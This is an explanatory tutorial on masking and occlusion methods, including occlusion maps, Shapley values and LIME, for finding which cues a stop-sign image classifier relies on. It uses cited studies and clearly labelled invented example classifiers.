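# Masking Images to Find Which Cues a Stop-Sign Classifier Uses

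## How a classifier scores a stop sign, and what counts as a cue

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and scores each label on a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "yield sign" or "no entry". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute these scores using thousands or millions of numbers adjusted during training on labelled pictures. No programmer writes down what a stop sign looks like, so nobody can read the program to find out which features of the sign the scores depend on. One way to find out is masking, in which a researcher covers part of the picture and records how the score changes. Masking works on any image classifier. The stop sign is a convenient example because it has only a handful of distinct features, and it matters in practice because a self-driving car that misses one can cause a crash.

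### From pixels to a score

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a much shorter one, with one score per label.

Road-sign classifiers are usually tested on a benchmark with 43 labels. In *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe how they built it. They recorded about ten hours of daytime video while driving around Germany in 2010, then cut out more than 50,000 pictures of over 1,700 physical signs. A classifier for this benchmark takes the pixels of one picture and outputs 43 scores, one for each label.

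In most networks, the last step turns 43 raw outputs into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each raw output and divides each result by their sum, so that the scores are positive and add up to one. With three labels and raw outputs of 5 for "stop sign", 2 for "yield sign" and 1 for "no entry", the scores are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If the raw output for "yield sign" rises to 5 and nothing else changes, the stop-sign score drops to about 0.50, although the evidence for a stop sign is as strong as before. Because each score depends on the raw outputs for all the labels, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean weaker evidence for that label.

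Training sets the program's adjustable numbers. The program scores a labelled picture, a formula called the loss measures how far the correct label's score falls short of one, and training then changes each number slightly to reduce the loss. After many thousands of repetitions, the scores are mostly right. The loss depends only on the scores and the correct label, not on the reason for the label. Using any regularity that separates the stop signs in the training pictures from everything else in them will therefore reduce the loss, whether or not a driver would recognise it as a reason to stop.

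### What a stop sign offers

American stop signs follow a national manual, the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023). It reserves the octagon for the stop sign, and it standardises shapes and colours so that drivers recognise signs promptly. The face is red with a white border and the word STOP in white. The colours and the word are less exclusive than the outline. The small ALL-WAY plaque below some stop signs is also white on red, and the manual lists a rectangular sign with the words "Stop Here on Red".

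Two more candidate cues lie outside the sign's face. The sign usually stands on a pole, and it usually has a junction behind it because FHWA prescribes stop signs for approaches to an intersection where a full stop is always required. The six candidates are therefore the octagonal outline, red face, white border, lettering, pole and junction.

The cues on a stop sign are not equally visible at every distance. A Maryland State Highway Administration drawing of the 30-inch sign shows letters 10 inches high and a border three quarters of an inch wide. The smallest signs in the German benchmark measure 15 by 15 pixels. At that size, a sign with Maryland's proportions would have letters five pixels high and a border less than half a pixel wide, which the camera would blur into the surrounding colours. A classifier that must recognise distant signs may get little information from the border or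 the word, and more from the red.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the cues

One imaginary classifier gives a high score to anything red with eight sides. Another gives a high score to anything bearing the word STOP, whatever its colour or outline. Both are perfectly accurate on clean photographs of road signs, because the colour, shape and word appear together on every stop sign. If the sun has bleached a sign to pale pink but left its letters legible, only the lettering classifier finds it. The red-octagon classifier also wrongly reports a stop sign when shown a red octagonal advertisement with the word SALE.

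Many different rules can classify clean photographs perfectly. As a simplification, suppose that redness, octagon and word are each either present or absent. A rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Photographs of stop signs fix the answer for one combination (all three present, yes), and photographs of plain white signs fix another (all three absent, no). The other six can be assigned either answer, so 2⁶ = 64 rules have perfect accuracy. Adding pictures of the red ALL-WAY plaque fixes one more combination and leaves 32 rules, which still include both imaginary classifiers. Only pictures in which some of the cues appear without the others can rule out more, and these are rare because signs are standardised to help drivers.

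Developers can generate artificial images of some of the cue combinations that the training data leaves open. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) generated 105,500 artificial images of 211 classes of German traffic sign in *Synset Signset Germany*, with computer-made dirt and wear on the sign faces. Training on signs with damaged colour but legible lettering would settle how the classifier scores that combination, though only for the kinds of wear that the generator produces.

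Real networks do learn rules that nobody intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, moons appeared only at the top left or bottom right, and moons were smaller. Shape, size and position would each have solved the task. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than random guessing once the researchers moved the objects, because it had used position. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a "shortcut" if it passes tests on data like the training data and fails elsewhere. Tests on similar data cannot show which rule a network has learned, however many pictures they contain.

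The German benchmark tests classifiers on pictures similar to the ones they were trained on. Its makers made sure that no physical sign appears in both the training and test sets, but both sets come from the same ten hours of driving. The best entry in the first round of their competition scored 98.98%, or roughly 130 mistakes in more than 12,500 pictures. *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (2015) reports that a committee of 25 networks later reached 99.46%, against 98.84% for people. These scores are impressive, but they don't show which cues the classifiers use.

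LeCun (2011), in *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks*, reported 98.97% accuracy for a network that took colour images and came second in the competition. Stallkamp and colleagues include a remark from its developers that they had since obtained better networks without colour information. A network can therefore classify road signs almost perfectly without using colour, so the 98.97% figure does not show how much the colour network relied on it. By contrast, *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) presents a network with a built-in module for shape and colour, on the ground that these are the two most discriminative attributes of a sign. That is a reasonable design choice, but it is not evidence of which cues other networks use.

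Training the same network on the same data more than once can produce classifiers that use different rules. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a common network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Their accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. Even on the ordinary pictures, two copies gave different labels to 16% of them on average. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process underspecified because it can produce many classifiers that perform equally well on the test, and the test results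 don't show which one has the right structure. A finding about which cues one stop-sign classifier uses therefore may not hold for another trained the same way.

Mistakes on the road reveal less about a classifier's cues than a proper test does. In 2020 Burger King built an advertising campaign around a video in which a Tesla appeared to mistake the chain's restaurant sign for a stop sign and slow down, as reported in The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020). The evidence is thin. According to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs*, several owners posted pictures for the campaign and none of them reproduced the error, although Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) mentions owners who complained of the same confusion. If the video is genuine, the system did not need the word STOP, but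 nobody can tell from the braking whether the sign's colour, rough outline or height above the road misled it.

### Regions, cues and surroundings

A region is a set of pixels defined only by its position in the image, such as the middle third of the sign or the top left corner of the photograph. A cue is a property of the scene that the classifier responds to, such as redness, the octagonal outline or the lettering. Masks act on regions, but the interesting questions are about cues, which do not correspond one-to-one with regions.

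The middle of the sign contains two possible cues, redness and lettering, so if a researcher covers it and the score falls, either could be responsible. Redness extends over nearly the whole face, so a patch over the middle hides all of the word but only some of the red. The outline runs around the edge, and a small patch over one corner leaves the other seven in view. Converting a photograph to greyscale removes the colour without covering any region, and leaves the outline and the word where they were. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also define cues without reference to a particular place in the image. They define colour as chromatic information independent of layout, shape as spatial arrangement and contour (of the whole object or of its parts), and texture as repetitive pattern and fine surface detail.

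Cues can also come from the surroundings, which are everything in the image outside the face of the sign, including the pole, the road, the junction and the sky. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that captioned an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) lists ImageNet classes that several networks still detect in the background after a mask has removed the object. For "basketball", the background often contained players and a court. A junction could similarly act as a cue for a stop sign.

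Whether a classifier can use a sign's surroundings depends on how the picture is framed. The pictures in the German benchmark include a margin of only about 10% around the sign, so a classifier that receives only these pictures has almost no surroundings to use. A classifier that receives the whole view through the windscreen can also use the pole and the junction.

### The classifier's place in the vehicle

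A classifier only labels the picture it receives, so a detector has to find where the signs are in a camera image. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) describes the traditional approach, in which one step searches the image for candidate signs, typically by shape and colour, and the next classifies or rejects each candidate. Many newer detectors do both jobs in a single network. Either way, a detector can fail in a way that a classifier cannot, by proposing no candidate where there is a sign.

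Detection and classification belong to perception, the stage that turns sensor data into a description of the scene. *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) lists four other modules of a self-driving system. Localization works out where the vehicle is. Planning chooses a path and a speed, including whether to stop. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. System management supervises the other modules and handles faults. A label has to pass through some of these modules before it affects the brakes. For example, in a field experiment in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), one model labelled 34 signs, a registration step tied each label to a 3D position, and a second model wrote out the implied traffic rule.

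Researchers can look for cues inside a network if they have access to its internal values. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) attach small extra outputs to a network's inner layers and train them on labelled examples to detect properties such as "red" or "octagonal". They then search for slight pixel changes that break a rule such as "no octagon, therefore no stop sign". If the search succeeds, the network still labels the picture a stop sign while its octagon output indicates that no octagon is present. Checking only the label would miss this failure. The technique also requires a set of labelled examples for every property of interest.

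An investigator can cover any pixels in a photograph and read the classifier's new scores, even without access to its internals. But a mask can only hide a region of the image, and that region may contain several cues. It is therefore unclear how much masking can reveal about whether the "stop sign" score depends on the red, the eight sides, the word or the junction.

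## Covering one part of the image at a time

The simplest masking experiment slides a small opaque square, called a patch, across a photograph and runs the classifier again at each position. If the "stop sign" score falls sharply when the patch covers the lettering but barely moves when it covers the sky, the score depends on something in or around the lettering. Researchers call this method occlusion sensitivity analysis. It produces an occlusion map, a picture showing how much covering each part of the photograph lowers the score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, points out that the method can be used even on commercial networks that outsiders can query but not inspect.

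### The procedure

Write s(x) for the score that the classifier gives to the chosen label on the whole image x, and s(x, j) for the score on the same image with the patch at position j. The drop at position j is

d(j) = s(x) − s(x, j).

Neighbouring patches usually overlap, so most pixels lie under several of them. The value of the map at a pixel p is the average drop over the n(p) positions at which the patch covers p:

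m(p) = (sum of d(j) over those positions) ÷ n(p).

In practice the researcher goes through five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the whole image and record the score for the label of interest.
2. Choose the size of the patch, the fill value and the stride, which is the number of pixels the patch moves each time.
3. Put the patch in the top left corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill value, run the classifier and record the drop.
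4. Restore the original pixels, move the patch one stride to the right and repeat. At the end of a row, go back to the left edge and move down one stride.
5. When the patch has visited every position, average the drops for each pixel and turn the averages into colours.

With a patch 32 pixels wide and a stride of 16, a pixel well inside the image lies under four patches. If the four drops are 0.60, 0.50, 0.10 and 0, the pixel's value is their average, 0.30. A pixel in the corner lies under only one patch, so its value comes from a single run.

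Captum, a library of explanation tools for neural networks, averages overlapping patches in this way. The MathWorks manual page for *occlusionSensitivity*, a similar function in MATLAB, describes another option, keeping one value per patch position and interpolating between them to produce a map the size of the photograph. The interpolated map looks smooth and detailed, but it contains only one measurement per patch position.

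The classifier runs once for each patch position, plus once for the uncovered image. For a square image W pixels wide, a patch k pixels wide and a stride of t, there are (W − k)/t + 1 positions along each side. An image 224 pixels wide with a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 16 therefore has 13 × 13 = 169 positions. A stride of 1 gives 193 × 193 = 37,249. If a run takes five milliseconds, the map takes less than a second with a stride of 16 and about three minutes with a stride of 1.

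Elaborate versions of this method take much longer. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) moved a 10-pixel patch one pixel at a time and ran the classifier ten times at each position, with different contents in the patch. A 224-pixel image needs more than 460,000 runs. Each map took between 20 and 70 minutes, depending on the network. *Beyond Occlusion* (Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues, 2025) looked for a faster alternative to covering parts of the image in a system that detects prostate cancer, because slow maps were delaying the system's development and the team's work with pathologists. The team chose a method that was at least ten times faster and found no loss of quality.

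### Object or background

The usual reference for the technique is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Neural networks had recently become much better at labelling photographs, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a network located the object or just used the background. Their network had eight layers and had learned 1,000 labels from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They moved a grey square over three test photographs and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct label and which label was most probable.

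One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. "Pomeranian" remained the top label for most positions of the square, but the top label became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was visible.

The second photograph, labelled "car wheel", is more relevant to stop signs. Zeiler and Fergus also examined the group of units in one of the network's later layers that responded most strongly to the picture. Those units responded to the text on the car, but the label's probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. A network can therefore contain units that respond strongly to lettering even if its final score doesn't depend much on the lettering, and a researcher who looked only at the units would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

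The third photograph showed an Afghan hound with several people. The strongest units responded to the people's faces, but the score depended on the dog. The 2014 conference version by Zeiler and Fergus lists nine other labels that ranked first for at least one position of the square, including "mortarboard", "fur coat" and "ice lolly". *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) treats the confusion with "ice lolly" as a reason to investigate the picture further.

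Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the objects, since covering them made the correct label much less probable. That is reasonable for these three photographs, because the scores would have stayed high if the background had been enough by itself. But three photographs can't show how often a network with 1,000 labels relies on the background, and this may vary by label.

The colours in such maps can represent different quantities, so it helps to check which one is plotted. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the remaining probability, so low values mark the important places, whereas the MATLAB function plots the drop in probability, so high values mark them. In both cases, the colour at a place describes how the classifier scored the image when the patch covered that place, not how it scored that place alone.

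### A traffic-light classifier

Nexar, a dash-cam company, ran a competition to label whole dash-cam photographs "red light", "green light" or "no traffic light". Brailovsky describes his entry in *How I learned deep learning in 10 weeks and won $5,000*. Nexar supplied 18,659 labelled photographs, but the labels did not say where the light was. His best single network was right more than 94% of the time.

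Nothing in this training directed the network to the traffic lights. Cars stand still at red lights, so a network could do fairly well by using the cars instead. In *Visualizing which part of an image a neural network uses to recognize traffic lights*, Brailovsky tested this possibility on a photograph that the network labelled "red light" with 99.99% probability. He moved a 64-pixel grey patch across the photograph in steps of 16 pixels. The probability was lowest where the patch covered the traffic light. A 16-pixel patch gave the same result but marked a much smaller area. The network was therefore using the light, at least on this photograph.

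A single moving patch can miss redundant cues because it hides only one at a time. Brailovsky tested a photograph with two green lights, either of which was enough for the network's prediction. The network's initial probability was 99.99%, and no position of a 32-pixel patch lowered it below 99.909%, even though one position completely covered a light. The first map therefore seemed to show that no part of the image mattered. When Brailovsky kept that light covered and repeated the procedure, covering the second light lowered the probability to 0.25%.

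Brailovsky also used the maps to investigate mistakes. Many involved scenes with one red and one green light, where the map highlighted the wrong one. In another photograph, the network detected a traffic light where there was none, and the map showed that the score depended on an illuminated parking sign on the right, not on a second parking sign on the left. Such maps considerably narrow the search for the cause of a mistake, but as Brailovsky notes, they don't show why the network focuses on a particular place.

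The maps were of little use when the network overlooked a real traffic light, because no part of the image stood out. The label "no traffic light" depends on something being absent, and covering one small part of a scene rarely changes that. For a stop-sign classifier, this means the method helps least with the more dangerous mistake, which is overlooking a real sign. Brailovsky's checks were informal, and he points out that self-driving cars use more sophisticated detection methods and more sensors than his network.

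### An invented stop-sign classifier

If the researcher already knows which parts of a sign are of interest, the mask can follow their outlines instead of being a square patch. The numbers below are invented, for a classifier called classifier A and a single clear photograph of a stop sign at a junction. The first mask is a rectangle over the word STOP, the second is a ring over the edge of the sign, including the white border, and the third covers everything outside the sign's face.

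| Part covered | Stop-sign score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | – |
| Letters | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Rim | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Surroundings | 0.95 | 0.02 |

On this photograph, covering the letters lowers classifier A's score far more than covering the rim or the surroundings. The classifier still scores 0.95 without the pole or the junction, so it doesn't need them to recognise this sign. If the developers were worried that it had learned to recognise junctions, this should reassure them, at least for this photograph.

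The rectangle hides four white letters and the red between them, so classifier A's score would fall whether the classifier reads the word STOP or responds to any white marks on a red background. In the second case, it would give a similar score to a sign reading SPOT.

The small drop for the rim shows only that the outline adds little while the letters are visible. When the letters are masked, the outline might be the main reason the score is still 0.31 and not close to zero. The table can't be used to check this because it has no row with both parts masked. It also has no results for the red areas above and below the word, which none of the three masks covered.

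The drops are not shares of the score. They add up to 0.77, and they don't have to add up to 0.97 or any other number, so the table doesn't support the statement "two thirds of the decision comes from the letters." Some of the 0.66 drop may even be a reaction to the grey rectangle itself, which doesn't look like anything on a real road.

These results are for one photograph and one trained network. If the sign were distant and its letters too small to read, the same classifier would have to use cues other than the letters. To make a general statement about classifier A, a developer has to repeat the measurement on many photographs, and again after retraining, because D'Amour and colleagues found differences between copies of one network.

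### Patch size and stride

A patch that is too small hides too little to change the score, and one that is too large hides several things at once. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) demonstrated both problems using patches between 5 and 53 pixels wide on a picture of a tennis ball against a blank background 224 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the maps for patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels were blank, although the ball was the only thing in the picture. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball.

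The averaging causes the enlargement. Every patch that touches the ball produces a drop, and the procedure credits that drop to all the pixels under the patch, including those showing only background. With a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 1, a single decisive pixel would produce a mark 63 pixels wide. On an occlusion map of a stop sign, a bright area extending past the sign's edge is therefore not evidence that the classifier uses the surroundings.

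The right patch size depends on the sign's size in the photograph. On a sign 150 pixels wide with the Maryland proportions, the letters are 50 pixels high, so a 32-pixel patch cannot hide a whole letter. The map might show only small drops across the word, even though hiding the whole word would lower the score sharply. On a sign 15 pixels wide, the size of the smallest in the German benchmark, the same patch hides the whole sign. The map would then show that the sign matters, but would not separate the effect of the letters from that of the rim.

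Bansal and colleagues also tested how patch size affects the maps, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. Replacing a 29-pixel patch with one of the other sizes changed the maps considerably, more than changing the settings of two other explanation methods changed theirs. Changing the size by one pixel, from 53 to 52 or 54, left the maps looking almost identical. But for the two ordinary networks, the score for how accurately the maps located the object varied by about 10%.

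There is no agreed rule for choosing the patch size. Zintgraf and colleagues found that 10-pixel patches gave a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness on ImageNet photographs. The MATLAB function's default is 20% of the image width, or 45 pixels on a 224-pixel image, with a stride of 10%. PyTorch's *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses a 45-pixel patch with a stride of 9 and advises choosing a patch large enough to change the object's appearance. Because these sizes differ, it makes sense to make maps with several of them, as Brailovsky did, and to trust only what appears in more than one.

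A smaller stride samples the image more finely, but halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs. The stride should not be larger than the patch, because some pixels would then never be covered, and Captum enforces this limit. A small stride can't make up for a large patch. The measurements are closer together, but each one still measures the effect of hiding a 32-pixel patch of the sign.

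### Which score to record

The stop-sign score alone doesn't always show whether another label has overtaken "stop sign". When the letters are covered, classifier A gives "stop sign" a score of 0.31, leaving 0.69 for the other labels. If there are 42 of them and they share it evenly, each gets less than 0.02, and "stop sign" is still the top label by a margin of 0.29. But a stop sign with a pale rectangle over its letters looks similar to a "no entry" sign, which is red with a white bar across it. If "no entry" scores 0.60, the classifier gives the wrong label by the same margin. The stop-sign score drops by 0.66 in both cases. Recording the highest score among the other labels, or at least the top label at each position as Zeiler and Fergus did, distinguishes the two cases.

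A researcher with access to the network's raw outputs can map those instead of the probabilities. In the earlier three-label example, the stop-sign probability fell from 0.94 to 0.50 only because the raw output for "yield sign" rose. If covering part of a photograph had that effect, a probability map would show a drop of 0.44 there, while a map of the stop sign's raw output would show no drop. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two kinds of map on a photograph of an elephant, for which the network's three highest-scoring labels were all kinds of elephant. The raw-output maps looked alike for all three labels because the same features identify any elephant. The probability maps differed, and showed that the network used the ears to tell the three kinds apart.

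Raw outputs are therefore better for showing which parts of the image count as evidence for a stop sign, while probabilities are better for showing which parts make the classifier choose "stop sign" over the alternatives. The two maps could look quite different for a red sign with white markings, because it resembles several other signs.

Probabilities also make changes near 0 and 1 look small. When a label's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the drop is only 0.009, but the combined probability of all the other labels rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01. Log-odds show such changes more clearly. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. They fall from 6.9 to 4.6 in this example, a drop of 2.3. A fall from 0.500 to 0.491 is the same size in probability but only 0.04 in log-odds.

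In Brailovsky's photograph with two green lights, the fall from 99.99% to 99.909% is a drop of about 2.2 in log-odds. The first map did contain a signal, exactly where the patch covered the traffic light, but it was too small to see on the probability scale. Close to certainty, the log-odds depend on decimal places that most reports leave out. Here 99.99% is a rounded number, so the figure of 2.2 is rough, and the drop before rounding could have been anything from 1.8 to 2.9.

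For classifier A, the change of scale preserves the order of the parts but alters the proportions:

| Part covered | Drop in probability | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 0.66 | 4.3 |
| Rim | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| Surroundings | 0.02 | 0.5 |

Covering the letters matters about seven times as much as covering the rim when measured in probability, and about three times as much in log-odds. Neither ratio is more correct. If the vehicle acts on any stop-sign score above a fixed threshold, probabilities show directly whether covering a part takes the score below it. Log-odds are more useful for finding weak evidence in a photograph that the classifier is almost certain about. A map should show which scale it uses, because the same runs can make the rim look trivial or fairly important.

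### When covering something raises the score

A drop can be negative, meaning that the score rose when the patch hid that place. MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* gives the example of a dog that is a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel. The network GoogLeNet had no label for that cross and gave "miniature poodle" a score of only 0.23, with "Tibetan terrier" third at 0.11. Hiding the dog's mouth or legs raised the poodle score. A separate map for "Tibetan terrier" showed that the mouth was evidence for that label.

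This suggested that the network would label photographs dominated by her face "Tibetan terrier". MathWorks tried one, and the network gave it that label with a score of 0.57. One photograph is weak evidence that the network would make the mistake consistently, but the procedure is good because it used the map to predict a specific failure and then tested that prediction on a new photograph.

In a street photograph containing both a stop sign and a yield sign, covering the yield sign would probably raise the stop-sign probability, because the probabilities have to add up to one. A negative area therefore doesn't necessarily contain anything that looks unlike a stop sign. Similarly, Zintgraf and colleagues found that parts of a cockatoo's body counted against "cockatoo" on their map. They think those parts were most likely evidence for the network's second choice, "white wolf".

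Some methods discard negative values. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) does so because its purpose is to find places where covering lowers the score. This simplifies the map but removes clues about which other label is competing. Averaging can also hide these clues. If a pixel lies under one patch with a drop of 0.4 and another with a drop of −0.4, its average is zero, the same as for a pixel in empty sky.

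### Faster maps from gradients

A researcher with access to the network's internals can avoid most of the runs by computing the gradient of a score, a list of the rates at which the score would change if each pixel value changed slightly. Computing the whole list takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. *Lecture 8* (Krishna, 2025) describes the standard way to draw it as a map, which is to compute the gradient of the label's raw output, ignore the signs, and keep the largest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel.

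The gradient can also be used to estimate the score after covering a patch. If g(i) is the gradient for pixel value i, and the patch changes that value by c(i), the new score is approximately the old score plus the sum of g(i) × c(i) over all the values under the patch. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* uses this formula to avoid running the network separately for every patch. The formula assumes the patch changes the input only slightly. Replacing a white letter with grey changes each of its pixels a lot, so the estimate could be well off on a large, clear stop sign.

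Gradients can also be close to zero at pixels that matter, because small changes may barely affect the score when a classifier is nearly certain. Bansal and colleagues call this saturation, and add that the maps of ordinary networks are often noisy. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, note that many fast methods produce maps resembling the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines. This is a problem for stop signs because an edge detector would highlight the octagon and the four letters whether or not the classifier used them.

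Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses gradients at one of the network's last layers, where the image is represented as a coarse grid. MathWorks reports that it usually gives maps similar to occlusion maps, in less time and with no settings to adjust, but that it can miss fine detail. In GoogLeNet the grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. A stop sign of that width takes up about one cell, so the grid is too coarse to separate its letters from its rim.

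## Covering several parts together

Brailovsky's photograph with two green lights is an example of redundancy, in which either of two parts is enough for the prediction, so covering one alone changes little. Redundancy is likely with stop signs because their main cues always appear together. To detect it, a researcher has to cover several parts at once, which makes it harder to choose what to cover and to summarise the results.

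### Either the letters or the rim

Suppose another classifier, B, scores one clear photograph of a stop sign. Three masks divide the photograph into the middle of the sign with its letters (L), the rim (R) and the surroundings (S). Each part is either visible or covered, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations.

| Visible parts | Stop-sign score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| S | 0.15 |
| L | 0.90 |
| R | 0.90 |
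| L and S | 0.92 |
| R and S | 0.92 |
| L and R | 0.95 |
| All three | 0.97 |

Covering the letters alone lowers classifier B's score by 0.05, from 0.97 to 0.92. Covering the rim alone has the same effect, and covering the surroundings lowers the score by 0.02. Covering the letters and the rim together lowers it to 0.15, a drop of 0.82, which is more than eight times the sum of the two separate drops. A developer who covered only one part at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier hardly depends on anything in the photograph.

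One remedy is to cover every pair of patches, but the number of runs grows quickly. An occlusion map with 169 patch positions has 14,196 pairs, which take a little over a minute to test at five milliseconds per run. If any one of three parts is enough for the classifier to recognize the sign, the researcher has to cover three patches at a time, and the 790,244 possible triples take about 66 minutes. Most methods therefore either sample the combinations or search for a particularly informative one.

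### Shapley values

Shapley values summarise all the combinations in one number per part. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute more in some line-ups than in others. Here the players are the parts of the image and the winnings are the score.

Imagine starting with everything covered and uncovering the parts one by one. The Shapley value of a part is the average rise in the score at the moment it appears, over all possible orders. For the letters and classifier B, the six orders give:

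| Order of uncovering | Rise when L appears |
|---|---|
| L, R, S | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
| L, S, R | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
| R, L, S | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| R, S, L | 0.97 − 0.92 = 0.05 |
| S, L, R | 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77 |
| S, R, L | 0.97 − 0.92 = 0.05 |

The rises add up to 2.62, and the letters' value is a sixth of that, or 0.437. The rim has the same value because its scores match those of the letters throughout the table. The same calculation gives 0.047 for the surroundings.

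In general, let v(T) be the score when only the parts in the set T are visible, and let M be the number of parts. The Shapley value of part i is

φ(i) = sum over all sets T without i of [|T|! × (M − |T| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)],

where |T| is the number of parts in T. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in T come before i.

Classifier B's three values add up to 0.92, the difference between its score for the whole photograph (0.97) and its score with everything covered (0.05). The single-part drops add up to only 0.12. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) set three requirements for explanations that give each part a number and add the numbers up. The first is that the sum must equal the difference between the two scores. The second is that a part missing from the input gets zero. The third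 is that if the classifier changes so that a part's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is visible, that part's value must not fall. Lundberg and Lee used earlier results from game theory to show that only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

For classifier B, averaging corrects the error from the single masks. The letters and the rim have values about nine times as large as that of the surroundings, because the average includes both the orders in which the letters appear before the rim and those in which the rim appears first. Like the drops in the previous section, these values depend on the scale. The surroundings account for 5% of the total in probability and 10% in log-odds.

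### What the average hides

The letters' Shapley value of 0.437 is an average of how much the classifier's score rises when the letters are uncovered. Some of these rises are near 0.8 and others are 0.05, but none is close to 0.437, whichever other parts are visible. Covering the letters therefore doesn't lower the score by 0.437. The three Shapley values also don't show that either the letters or the rim alone is enough for the classifier to recognize the sign.

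A second invented classifier, the mirror classifier, shows this. In the order of the first table, its scores are 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.10, 0.12, 0.12, 0.87 and 0.97. It gives a high score only when both the letters and the rim are visible, and gives 0.10 to either alone. Its Shapley values are still 0.437, 0.437 and 0.047, exactly the same as classifier B's. The large rises in score now come from whichever of the two parts appears second instead of first, but each part's average rise is the same.

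The two classifiers have identical Shapley values, but the difference between them would matter on a road. If the letters on this sign were covered, classifier B would still give it 0.92, while the mirror classifier would give it 0.12.

When there are only a few parts, the simplest solution is to publish the score for every combination alongside the averages. Six hand-drawn parts of a stop sign need 64 runs, which take a third of a second at five milliseconds each. But each additional part doubles the number of runs. Twenty parts need more than a million runs, or about an hour and a half, and a grid of 49 squares would take about 89,000 years.

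Sampling makes larger numbers of parts manageable. A researcher can average over a random selection of orders, or fit a simple formula to the scores of randomly masked images. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* reported in 2016 that fitting a formula gave much more accurate Shapley values than averaging over orders for a decision tree with ten inputs.

### LIME: a simple formula for many masked images

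LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, popularised fitting such a formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. On a stop sign, one superpixel might be a letter and another a stretch of the red background. LIME then greys out random selections of superpixels, runs the classifier on each masked image and fits a linear formula to the scores:

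g(z) = w(0) + w(1)z(1) + … + w(M)z(M).

Here z(i) is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The weight w(i) is the explanation: it estimates how much superpixel i adds to the score. The fit minimises

sum over the masked images of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²,

where f(z) is the classifier's score for the masked image. The factor π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²) gives more influence to masked images that are close to the original, with D measuring the distance between them. The kernel width σ sets how quickly this influence fades. To keep the explanation short, LIME also limits the number of superpixels with a weight other than zero, for example to ten.

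The kernel width can determine whether LIME detects redundancy. If all eight of classifier B's combinations count equally, the best-fitting weights are 0.43 for the letters, 0.43 for the rim and 0.04 for the surroundings, close to the Shapley values. If σ is very small, only the original and the images with one part covered have much influence, and the weights approach 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02. LIME then reproduces the misleading result of the single masks. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values, and derived a weighting that does. For M parts, k of them visible, it is

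(M − 1) ÷ [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

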